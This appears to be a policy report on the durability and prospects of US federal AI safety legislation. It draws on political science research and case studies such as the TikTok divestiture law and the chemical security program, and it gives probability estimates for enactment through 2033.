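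Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied whether Congress kept funding federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, in *Five myths about the future of Obamacare*, a program had about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, after which the risk slowly declined. At that rate, about 90 percent of programs would last ten years. The risk rose when the party balance in Congress moved away from what it had been when the program was created. However, these were spending programs, whose recipients notice when the money stops, while few people would notice if companies stopped filing safety frameworks.

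None of these studies shows whether a policy would have arrived anyway. Freitas-Groff, in *How long do policy changes matter?*, came closer by comparing more than 800 state referendums since 1900 that barely passed or barely failed. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. The most likely explanation is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. The gap was smaller for policies likely to draw more public interest after the vote, and proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. Interest in AI will probably grow, so a federal AI law may be less secure than these averages suggest, and a defeated bill is more likely to return.

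### Whether bipartisan laws last longer

Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. This seems to contradict the advice advocates often hear, that they should seek votes from both parties because a law that only one party supports will not survive the next election.

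Their definition of a diverse coalition explains most of the conflict. They call a coalition diverse when different parties held the presidency and Congress, or when the House and Senate were ideologically far apart, not when members of both parties voted for the law. A later report on Shipan's research, on the grants website Grantome, adds that less divisive and less complex laws lasted longer. Patashnik and Zelizer also cite the two researchers' finding that laws with more roll-call opposition are more likely to be amended later. So a large bipartisan majority helps a law last, while divided government hurts its chances.

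Laws passed under divided government tend to be less durable, possibly because parties sharing power leave hard questions vague, and each tries to settle them its own way when it gains more control. Any AI law enacted in 2027 or 2028 will come from a divided government, so it would start with this disadvantage, though a lopsided vote might offset some of it.

Maltzman and Shipan also counted a law as changed when Congress amended it, even if the amendment made it stronger. Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1970, 1977 and 1990, mostly to demand more of polluters. These amendments count as instability by their measure, though few environmentalists would call the act a failure. A law on a fast-moving technology will need some amendment to keep working.

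A larger study, the University of Texas dissertation *The roots of legislative durability*, tracks all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The longest-lasting provisions usually went to several committees, received long deliberation under open rules, came to a vote before the last moments of a session, and were in bills without unrelated material. A provision that negotiators add to a defense bill in December has almost none of these advantages. The rush may not cause the fragility, since Congress may rush provisions that would have been fragile anyway. Still, adding an AI law to a defense bill, the easiest way to enact one, could make the law easier to undo.

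The table shows how differently these researchers define the end of a policy.

| Study | Policies followed | What counted as an end | What went with a longer life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragusa and Birkhead | Major federal laws, 1877 to 2012 | Repeal | Majorities that were divided or long in power |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Federal domestic programs created 1971 to 2003 | Loss of funding | A Congress like the one that created the program |
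| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant federal laws | Amendment, in either direction | Unified government and chambers that agreed |
| *The roots of legislative durability* | Every federal provision, 1789 to 2012 | End of the provision | Long deliberation and several committees |
| Freitas-Groff | State policies decided in close referendums | Policy no longer in force | Declining public attention |

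The Affordable Care Act counts as durable in the first row and as unstable in the third. Almost none of this research measures whether the government enforced the law, though enforcement may matter most for AI.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, in 1996 under divided government. Maltzman and Shipan's results would suggest an early amendment, but Congress has substantially narrowed the shield only once, in 2018, when it removed protection for platforms that facilitate sex trafficking by votes of 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate.

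An industry grew up relying on Section 230's liability shield and lobbies to keep it. Many Republican critics of the shield think platforms remove too much content, while many Democratic critics think they remove too little, so no replacement satisfies both.

Section 230's shield also needs no agency, budget or cooperation from the president. A company that is sued raises it as a defense, and a judge applies it. Federal preemption works the same way, because a company accused of breaking a state law can argue in court that federal law has displaced that law. A safety duty usually needs an official to enforce it. If one statute contained both preemption and a safety duty, as the FRONTIER Act would, a hostile administration could stop enforcing the duty while companies kept using the preemption clause in court.

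### Biden's AI order

President Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months because President Trump could revoke it with a signature. The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump took office.

The federal AI testing office continued after President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Commerce Department had created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Because the office worked with companies by voluntary agreement, a president who opposed regulation could more easily keep it.

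Freitas-Groff cites research showing that presidents repeal one another's executive orders even less often than governments repeal other policies. But most orders are obscure, and Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI order, so it was at greater risk than most. If Congress had put the order's reporting duty into a statute, Trump would have needed 60 senators to remove it, though he could still have declined to enforce it.

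### The chemical security program

In October 2006 Congress used a homeland security spending bill to create the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a program to protect chemical plants from terrorists. The program resembled many proposals for frontier AI. Companies assessed their own risks and wrote security plans, which the government approved and then checked through inspections. Congress set the program to expire after three years but renewed it many times.

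In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another two-year extension. With the August recess about to start, senators tried to pass it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, who would later block the AI kill switch bill, objected and questioned the program's value. The program expired on July 28. The government could no longer inspect about 3,200 high-risk plants or require them to follow their plans, and it stopped checking their workers against the terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress had still not restored the program.

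The program almost certainly had 60 supporters in the Senate, and the chemical industry's main trade group wanted to keep it. But passing the extension over an objection would have taken days of floor time. If the law had been permanent, Paul would have had to pass a bill to end the program, and he could not have done so.

### The TikTok law

The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok had nearly everything that is supposed to make a statute last. It passed with large majorities from both parties and had no expiry date. App stores and hosting companies had to drop the app if ByteDance missed the deadline of January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, but on January 20 Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok*.

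The order also required letters telling the companies that they had not broken the law and would face no liability, as Lawfare explains, and claimed that only the executive branch could enforce the law. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their stores in January, when they thought the government might collect the penalty, and put it back in February after they received the letters.

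The TikTok divestiture law let the president extend the deadline once, by 90 days, if a sale was making significant progress. Two investors claim that Trump issued five extensions totaling more than 450 days, according to Net Influencer. Some of them overlapped, and the actual delay was 368 days. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that on January 22, 2026, TikTok moved its American business into a joint venture in which Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX together own 45 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit.

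The administration also decided whether this deal satisfied the law, and issued an order declaring it a "qualified divestiture", according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee. The two investors, software engineers who own shares in Google's parent company and Meta, challenged the deal in a federal appeals court in March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They argue that the new company's ties to ByteDance break the statute. The government replied that they had filed too late and lacked standing, meaning a personal injury that entitles them to sue (MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026)). Courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so people who want enforcement have few other ways to get it.

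The Center for American Progress' *The TikTok deal leaves many questions unanswered* treats all this as an abuse of power, and the orders did go well beyond the single extension that Congress allowed. But the law still gave Trump leverage over ByteDance, which gave up majority ownership a year late. Companies that relied on the letters also still face some risk. The internet company Akamai warned its investors that it might face liability if the politics changed, according to Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't*.

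An AI developer that ignored a reporting duty under a friendly administration would face the same risk, but it would probably worry less than Akamai because fines in the pending AI bills are far smaller.

### Drift and computing thresholds

A law can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker popularized the term "drift" for this, and technology laws are especially prone to it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 lets investigators obtain emails without a search warrant once a provider has stored them for more than 180 days. In 1986 few people kept messages on a provider's computers for that long. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate did not act.

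Veto points protect a law's faults along with its strengths. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 chemicals on the market and set such a high standard of proof for restricting them that regulators limited only five in the next 40 years. In a study of repeals, the act would count as a success until Congress rewrote it in 2016.

A fixed computing threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, would quickly become outdated. If developers learned to reach the same capability with a sixth of the computing each year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations when the law passes would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and fall outside the law. Larger models trained above the threshold would still be covered, but smaller companies could release models as dangerous as those the law originally covered without having any duties under it.

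A fixed revenue threshold covers more companies as the industry grows and prices rise. California's definition of a large developer requires a company to pass both a revenue threshold and a computing threshold, so whichever becomes harder to meet decides who is covered. A company with billions in revenue could escape the heavier duties if its training method were efficient enough to stay below the computing threshold.

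Congress can let an agency adjust the threshold, but the statute should grant that power explicitly, because since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A hostile administration could also use the power to raise the threshold until the law covered nobody. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, which would leave it exposed to both drift and that risk.

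A better default would be a threshold that falls by a set fraction every year unless the agency publishes a reason to stop it. The law would then keep pace even if the agency did nothing. The threshold might eventually cover harmless models, so Congress could protect small developers by exempting those that spend less than a set amount on AI. A falling threshold would be easier to defend than a fixed one, though companies would object that they could not predict what the law would cover.

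### Sunsets

The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year sunset, meaning it would expire in 2004 unless Congress renewed it. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another gun bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but senators then voted down that bill, and the ban expired in September.

A sunset can help a bill pass because doubtful members can treat it as an experiment. It also forces Congress to reconsider a law that may have drifted from its purpose. *Lasting Legislation*, a law review article, responds to such arguments and concludes that permanent laws are generally better. It draws mainly on the tax code, where temporary provisions became common. Groups that profit from a tax cut will fight for its renewal, as internet companies did for the 1998 ban on internet access taxes. The public gains more from AI safety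 rules than any organized group does, so Congress is much more likely to let them lapse.

In a deal that combines duties with preemption, developers would end up with neither federal nor state rules if the duties expired after seven years and the preemption did not. Safety advocates should insist that the preemption end whenever the duties do. A stronger version would also end it if the government stopped funding or enforcing the duties. The statute would need a clear test for this, such as a failure to publish a yearly enforcement report. Industry would then have its own reason to keep the federal program alive, because state rules would return if it lapsed.

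Congress could get most of the benefit of a sunset without the risk of the law lapsing by requiring an outside review every few years and a vote on its recommendations. The existing law would remain in force if the vote failed.

### Money

The Affordable Care Act created a National Health Workforce Commission to study shortages of doctors and nurses. Congress never funded it, Scheffler notes, so it never did its work and its opponents did not have to repeal anything.

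Funding that doesn't depend on yearly spending bills is safer, but Congress can still cut it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to police lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but the next year Republicans used reconciliation to cut the maximum transfer from 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5 percent. Through reconciliation, 51 senators can change a safety law's funding even when the 60-vote rule protects the duties it imposes.

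Fees on developers have the same weakness, as the methane charge showed. Outside audits are less exposed because companies pay for them directly, so they would continue after a budget cut as long as the audit requirement remained and someone could enforce it. Auditors and licensed verification organizations would also have a commercial interest in defending the law. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that airline deregulation survived for a similar reason, because airlines had reorganized their businesses around it and going back would have been expensive.

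### Enforcers the president does not control

After the TikTok case, the most valuable protection against an administration that neglects to enforce a statute is probably a second enforcer. State attorneys general are the most practical choice. They have their own budgets and voters, and some will always belong to the party that doesn't hold the White House. They already enforce federal laws on spam and children's privacy, and the FRONTIER Act would also give them a role. Congress would have to state that a federal promise not to enforce the law does not bind them. Otherwise an administration might claim exclusive authority, as one did over TikTok.

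Private lawsuits would be harder for a president to stop than agency enforcement, as legislators have long understood. *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization* (Farhang 2021) discusses research on how members of Congress decide how a law will be carried out when the president's views are far from their own. Letting people sue is one of their main methods.

But private lawsuits are a poor way to enforce disclosure duties. The Supreme Court requires a person who sues in federal court to show a concrete injury, and a missing safety report seldom injures anyone in particular. An employee who lost a job for reporting a danger could sue, as could someone harmed by an unsafe model. Provisions allowing private lawsuits also helped defeat both federal privacy bills. Scheffler's tradeoff is severe here, because the provision that would best protect the law from the president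 may keep it from passing. A right to sue limited to employees who suffer retaliation would lose fewer votes.

### The president's power to remove commissioners

Advocates of regulation have often asked for an independent commission, whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president can remove only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research by the political scientist David Lewis showing that such commissions make policies more durable. The Supreme Court took away most of their protection from removal on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause.

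The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treated making binding rules, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court as executive power, which the president must control. The decision covers only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The Court did not decide whether the president can directly remove lower officials whom agency heads appoint.

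A new AI commission that enforced safety duties would have no such history to rely on. Congress could still give its members fixed terms, but the president could probably dismiss them on the first day. Lewis's finding comes from a period when such protections were effective, so it is weak evidence about commissions that Congress creates now.

One exception may remain. According to the National Law Review, the Court left room for an agency that exercises no executive power. A body that tested models and published the results, without making rules or bringing cases, might qualify. It could warn the public about a dangerous model but not stop its release. The Court did not define the limits of executive power, so a new president could test those limits by firing the body's members.

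The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote for any agency action. Either rule would slow a president who wanted to use the agency aggressively, but not one who wanted it idle, who could easily remove enough members to break the quorum. For a safety law, the supermajority rule would work better if it applied only to weakening or withdrawing a standard.

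Congress could also write most duties into the statute itself, so that they take effect without a commission vote or a new rule. The president could still refuse to enforce them, but state attorneys general would have a clear violation to take to court. The FRONTIER Act already does some of this. *Slaughter* changes little for it, because the act's strongest powers would belong to the Secretary of Commerce, whom presidents have always been able to fire.

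## When a comprehensive law could pass, and how likely it is

The odds of a federal AI safety law depend on how strong the law is, so a forecast has to define the law as well as set a deadline. Most of the laws Congress is discussing are one of three kinds. A narrow law writes the federal testing office into statute, pays for voluntary tests, or places a single duty on developers for one kind of danger. A reporting and audit law makes the largest developers publish and follow safety frameworks, report serious incidents and admit outside auditors, with penalties for violations. This is the weakest kind that counts as comprehensive. The third kind adds the power to stop releases by letting an official suspend or forbid a model.

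In the estimates below, a law counts once the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto, whether it passes alone or inside a must-pass bill. A stronger law also counts as each weaker kind. The FRONTIER Act would count as all three kinds if negotiators kept the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. Chip export controls don't count, because they place no safety duty on AI developers.

### What the White House has asked for

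In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework for federal AI legislation. CFO Dive reports that the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", while respecting "key principles of federalism". In particular, the framework calls for federal law to govern both standards for developing and testing AI, and state rules that would bind companies outside the state.

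Those two areas cover almost exactly what the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws regulate. A developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so a state rule about training nearly always affects conduct in other states. State laws on how people use AI would be safer.

The phrase "minimally burdensome" leaves the most room for bargaining. State law will already require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, so a federal version would add little to their costs. Annual audits are harder to describe as minimally burdensome, though Illinois will require them from 2028, and a power to suspend a model is harder still. If the phrase is read generously, the White House could accept a weak reporting law in exchange for a federal ceiling on state requirements.

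According to *Chilly reception from Democrats signals challenges for Trump's US AI framework* (Whitford, 2026), leading Democrats objected that the president was not offering enough regulation to replace the state laws. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat and vice chair of the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus, did not rule out preemption, but CFO Dive quotes him as saying it makes sense only if the federal standard is "truly comprehensive and protects Americans". Some Republicans are further from the White House on preemption than he is. Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called it a "non-starter" when the House draft came out in June, the Washington Examiner reported.

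Trump has since dismissed calls for mandatory rules several times. After the midterms, White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis said Trump was willing to work with Democrats, but not on "radical left policies" (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). The March framework is still the most specific statement of what the president would sign.

### The last weeks of the outgoing Congress

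Until January 3, 2027, Republican leaders decide what comes to a vote. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has changed his position considerably. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes a "light-touch" plan to block burdensome state rules and let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal ones. A year later, Cruz was negotiating over a duty for AI developers to prevent catastrophic risks. Senators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

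Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup would have to wait until these final weeks, which leave too little time for the full Senate to take up a bill and the House to vote on it.

In the House, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, for AI legislation rather than to Jay Obernolte. Scalise supports preemption but did not say how long it should last or which laws it should cover, according to the Miami Herald.

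Most Democrats also have a reason to wait for their own majorities. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year (Mills 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*), but he is in the minority until January. Republican leaders are the veto players who matter most before then, and Trump is unlikely to have to decide on a safety bill. A narrow provision could still pass in the defense bill or a year-end spending package.

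### 2027 and 2028

Senate Democrats must first choose a majority leader. Chuck Schumer is the front-runner, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging him. By one count in late November, 16 senators publicly supported Schumer and six supported Van Hollen, while three opposed Schumer but had not committed to another candidate and about 31 were undecided (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

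Van Hollen would bring existing bipartisan bills to the floor and set up a joint committee to write more. His plan includes mandatory independent evaluations, liability for developers, shutdown mechanisms, and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. Schumer's office promises "comprehensive legislation" on national security, workers and consumers, and says he has worked on it for months with the incoming committee chairs. Either leader would probably give an AI bill floor time. Van Hollen's plan has more provisions that would lose Republican votes, especially developer liability.

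Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair Senate Commerce. In December 2025 she attacked a Trump executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts over their AI laws, but she also asked for a "bipartisan national AI framework" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025). The newsletter *AI Tech Brief* later treated her openness to a national framework as significant, because Republicans then needed at least seven Democratic senators. In October 2026 she published principles that give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She refused to take up the 2022 privacy bill because its enforcement was weak, and she would probably judge an AI bill with preemption on its enforcement too.

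In a Democratic House, the Energy and Commerce chair would ordinarily go to Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, who opposed the 2025 moratorium. Zoe Lofgren of California wants to chair the Science Committee and promises "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan plans to push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability. Ted Lieu's commission of House Democrats promised Hakeem Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026.

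Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have both sponsored bills that would bind developers, so Democrats need two more Republicans to reach 60 votes. But the 56 Democrats may not all vote for the bill. Some of the new ones come from Kansas, Mississippi and Texas, and each Democrat who votes no means one more Republican is needed.

Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies gridlock, argues in Stevenson's article that because few senators sit near the ideological center, a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might move far enough to win a dozen. That would bring the total to 68 senators, one more than needed to override a veto. An override would also need about one in six House Republicans, and only three House Republicans signed the September letter urging their leaders to act on AI.

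Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions of this size were no longer inconceivable because Trump is politically weak. Wallach thinks they are most likely on bills that return power from the president to Congress, but the FRONTIER Act does the opposite by giving a cabinet member emergency powers, which may also make some Democrats hesitate. Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of the vetoed bills that presidents returned to it, but presidents mostly avoid vetoes they expect to lose.

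The president is therefore the decisive veto player for any law that imposes real duties. A compromise that satisfied him would probably include a federal ceiling on state rules, which would make Democrats who want to keep their states' laws the decisive players instead. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto should lead Congress to adopt light rules that address the main concerns.

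Democrats could instead send Trump a stronger bill and campaign on the veto. The letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office calls the next two years a "two-year audition" before the presidential election. Wallach expects the party to pass some popular bills that it knows Trump will reject.

Voters may also push Congress toward other AI issues. According to Hickok and Rotenberg's *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two topics, so it grouped voters angry about electricity bills with those afraid of losing control of AI. Two days after the election, Schumer named energy costs from data centers as a priority.

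Without a disaster, a safety law would most likely pass as part of a defense or spending package in December 2027 or December 2028. The later date has the advantage of falling after the 2028 election, when neither party could use the issue in the campaign.

### After January 2029

The veto player most likely to block a law depends on who wins the presidency in 2028. A Democratic president would probably sign a reporting law and might sign much more, which would leave the 60th senator as the main obstacle. Mills reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible candidate, has already set out a plan for regulating AI. Candidates in the Democratic primary may promise limits on AI development itself, which could make a bill harder to pass in 2029 by alienating the Republicans needed for 60 votes.

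Such a Congress might abolish the filibuster. Binder doubts that Democrats will do so in 2027, because Trump could still veto their bills and a later Republican majority would inherit the simple-majority rule. With a Democratic president, Democrats would benefit immediately from abolishing it, and the 51st senator could become the deciding vote.

A Republican president could sign a safety law too. Trump's successor would not be bound by Trump's past statements, and Hawley has shown that a Republican can build a reputation on regulating technology companies. If committees improve AI bills in 2027 and 2028, a new president could sign one within weeks of taking office, as Clinton did with family leave. The best chance would probably come in 2029 and 2030, before the midterm, when a new president's party usually loses House seats.

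### What experts have said about the odds

Most published forecasts use words rather than numbers.

| Date | Forecaster | Question | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Ross Broudy, lawyer | Comprehensive AI bill in 2026 | "Very bleak" |
| March 2026 | David Adams, lawyer | Sweeping bill in the near term | "A heavy lift"; narrower laws more realistic |
| March 2026 | Natasha Allen, lawyer | Comprehensive bill | "Probably grim" |
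| November 2026 | Reuters, in Claims Journal | Any AI legislation while Trump is president | "Steep odds" |
| November 2026 | Ed Mills, policy analyst at Raymond James | "Legislation", with no date or definition | "Much higher than people anticipate" |
| November 2026 | Casey Burgat, George Washington University | Bipartisan legislation of any kind | Not "a lot of room" |

CFO Dive collected the first three, and Stevenson quoted Burgat. With less than a month left, the lawyers look right about 2026, but predicting that a particular bill will fail is nearly always safe. Ed Mills's forecast is the most interesting because he thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. He also mentions must-pass bills as a route, but he doesn't define what would count, so the chip export controls in the defense bill could make his forecast come true.

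Newsweek reports that Nuala O'Connor, a former technology lawyer at Walmart, sees bipartisan support for "some form of regulation", which could mean required testing and published safety frameworks. Those measures closely match a reporting and audit law, but support for the idea does not by itself show that Congress is likely to enact one.

Investors also reacted to the midterms. Smith reports that technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the following days. Nobody can infer the odds of a safety law from that loss, because investors had other worries too.

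In a prediction market, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 9 cents implies a chance of about 9 percent. That chance applies to the event as the contract's rules define it. A contract on "AI regulation" might pay out for a law on deepfakes, and one that requires a signature by a set date might not pay if Congress overrode a veto a week later.

Prediction market prices for unlikely laws can also stay too high. Someone who thinks a 5-cent contract is worthless must put up 95 cents to bet against it and can earn only 5 cents. Over two years, that is a return of about 2.6 percent a year, which may be less than a savings account pays. Exchanges that pay interest on deposits reduce this problem.

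### How to build an estimate

The obvious way to estimate a bill's odds of passing is to multiply its chances of clearing each stage. The table uses invented numbers and assumes an 85 percent chance of ordinary politics and a 15 percent chance of a major shock, such as an AI accident that kills many people.

| Stage | Ordinary politics | After a major shock | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes the bill | 60% | 80% | 63% |
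| 60 senators support it | 25% | 80% | 33% |
| President signs it | 20% | 62.5% | 26% |
| All three | 3% | 40% | |

The overall probability is about 8.6 percent. Ordinary politics contributes 2.55 points (85 percent of 3 percent), and the shock contributes 6 points (15 percent of 40 percent), or about 70 percent of the total. A forecaster who considered each stage separately would multiply the three figures in the last column and get about 5.5 percent, which is too low.

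Multiplying the separate odds of the three stages gives the wrong result because the same shock affects all three. In this example, once a bill has passed both chambers, the chance that a shock has happened rises from 15 to 43 percent, and the chance that the president signs rises from 26 to 38 percent. Multiplying would work if the odds for each stage took the earlier successes into account, but few people can estimate such odds directly.

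Features that help a bill at one stage can also hurt it at a later one. For example, Democrats might pass a bill to provoke a veto, and the features that helped it through the House would then make the president less likely to sign it.

The estimate is most sensitive to the chance of a shock. Doubling that chance to 30 percent raises the estimate to about 14 percent, while doubling the chance of passage in ordinary politics to 6 percent raises it to about 11 percent. Forecasters need to define a shock by what happens in the world, such as deaths or billions of dollars in damage that people blame on a frontier model. The Hugging Face break-in was not a shock by this definition. Defining a shock as whatever makes Congress act would make the argument circular.

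### Estimates for each period

The ranges below are this report's own judgment. For 2027 and 2028, they assume a 20 to 35 percent chance of a major shock. No AI incident has yet caused harm on that scale, but developers are releasing more capable agents quickly. Mills reports that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent advances raise questions about whether future models can be released safely.

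| Kind of law, 2027–28 | Chance in ordinary politics | Chance after a shock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law or stronger | 30–45% | 65–80% | 37–57% |
| Reporting and audit law or stronger | 5–10% | 30–45% | 10–22% |
| Law with power to stop releases | 1–3% | 12–25% | 3–11% |

The low totals combine all the low figures, and the high totals combine all the high ones. For a reporting law, the low total is (80 percent × 5 percent) + (20 percent × 30 percent), or 10 percent.

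A narrow law has decent odds even without a shock, because a House committee has already approved the testing office, the White House has kept it running, and Congress will write two more defense bills before 2029 that could include it. The main obstacles are limited floor time and the negotiators of those bills.

About 2 percent of AI bills of any kind become law, and the estimate for a reporting law starts from that rate. The estimate for ordinary politics is higher because members of both parties have already written detailed bills and senior Republicans have negotiated over strong duties. It stays at or below 10 percent because the president and the Democrats would have to agree on preemption. Neither the White House framework nor Cantwell's statements rule out such a deal, but the two privacy bills show how easily one can fail.

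Even after a shock, the chance of a reporting law is below one half. Congress passed the 1962 drug law within three months of the thalidomide news, but it never passed a general data breach law after the Equifax theft. A shock might also push Congress toward a law on something else. Leicht argues in the late 2025 essay *The Night Before Preemption* that safety advocates lose influence within their own coalition as AI becomes a bigger political issue. These advocates want a few specific rules for frontier models, while the public's anger could produce many popular laws on jobs, children or data centers.

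A law with power to stop releases depends most on a shock, and at least three-quarters of its probability comes from scenarios that include one. All three recent frontier proposals with detailed duties, the FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act outline, include some version of this power. But it would be the easiest provision for negotiators to give up in return for the president's signature, unless an accident had just shown why officials need it.

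For the four years after January 2029, the most important factor is who is president. The estimates assume a 55 to 70 percent chance that the next president would sign a reporting law. With such a president, Congress has perhaps a 45 to 65 percent chance of passing one in four years, allowing for shocks. With an unwilling president, the chance is 12 to 25 percent. Weighting these ranges by the chance of each kind of president gives an overall chance of 30 to 53 percent. The other estimates for that period in the next table use the same method. The table rounds most results to the nearest 5 points. Each column except the last shows the chance that a law of that kind passes in the period if none has passed earlier.

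| Kind of law | To January 3, 2027 | 2027–28 | January 2029 to January 2033 | At any time before January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law or stronger | 5–15% | 35–55% | 50–70% | 70–90% |
| Reporting and audit law or stronger | Under 1% | 10–20% | 30–55% | 35–65% |
| Law with power to stop releases | Well under 1% | 3–10% | 10–25% | 10–30% |

At the middle of the range, a reporting law has about even odds of passing by January 2033, with most of the chance falling after Trump leaves office. These figures cover only enactment, so a law passed in 2028 would count even if the next administration declined to enforce it.

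The estimates for 2029 onward are much less reliable than the others, because they depend on an election two years away and on how capable AI is by then. They also assume that companies continue to accept existing state laws. If a large state gave officials the power to stop releases, developers would have a strong reason to seek a federal law, and the chance of a reporting law with a federal ceiling would rise in any of the three periods.

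## How blocking works, and what it achieved in 2025 and 2026

The obstacles that make a federal safety law unlikely before 2029 also protect existing state laws, because opponents of a federal override need to block it at only one veto point.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill must clear five veto points and has an 80 percent chance of clearing each one it reaches. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so its opponents block it about two times in three even though they are the weaker side at every stage. They can also choose which veto point to focus on. A group with few allies in the House can put all its effort into a handful of senators, and a group that would lose a committee vote may persuade the chair not to hold one.

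Blocking a bill defeats only that bill, and its sponsors can come back the next year or try another must-pass bill. If they made five such attempts and the results were independent, the chance that all five would fail would be only about 14 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a heavy defeat discourages sponsors but also teaches them what to change. Still, sponsors need to succeed only once, and the same veto points then protect the new law.

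### Research on lobbying

Studies of famous lobbying fights exaggerate how often policy changes, because most issues never become famous fights. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, avoided this problem by drawing a random sample of organizations from lobbying disclosure reports, weighted toward the most active. They asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years each. The issues ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities.

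After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it had not changed on 58, or about 60 percent. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed, the change was significant on 27 and modest on 13.

The researchers also estimated each side's chance of success within two years, with money, allies and other factors at typical levels. Defenders succeeded if the existing policy stayed in place, and challengers succeeded if it changed at least modestly.

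| Side | White House not working against it | White House working against it |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the existing policy | 88% | 29% |
| Wants to change it | 24% | 6% |

The rows come from separate models with different sets of issues, so the defenders' and challengers' chances don't add up to 100 percent. White House support made a large difference to both sides. Significant change followed within two years on 7 of the 12 issues where an administration pushed for change, but on only 1 of the 18 where it defended the existing policy.

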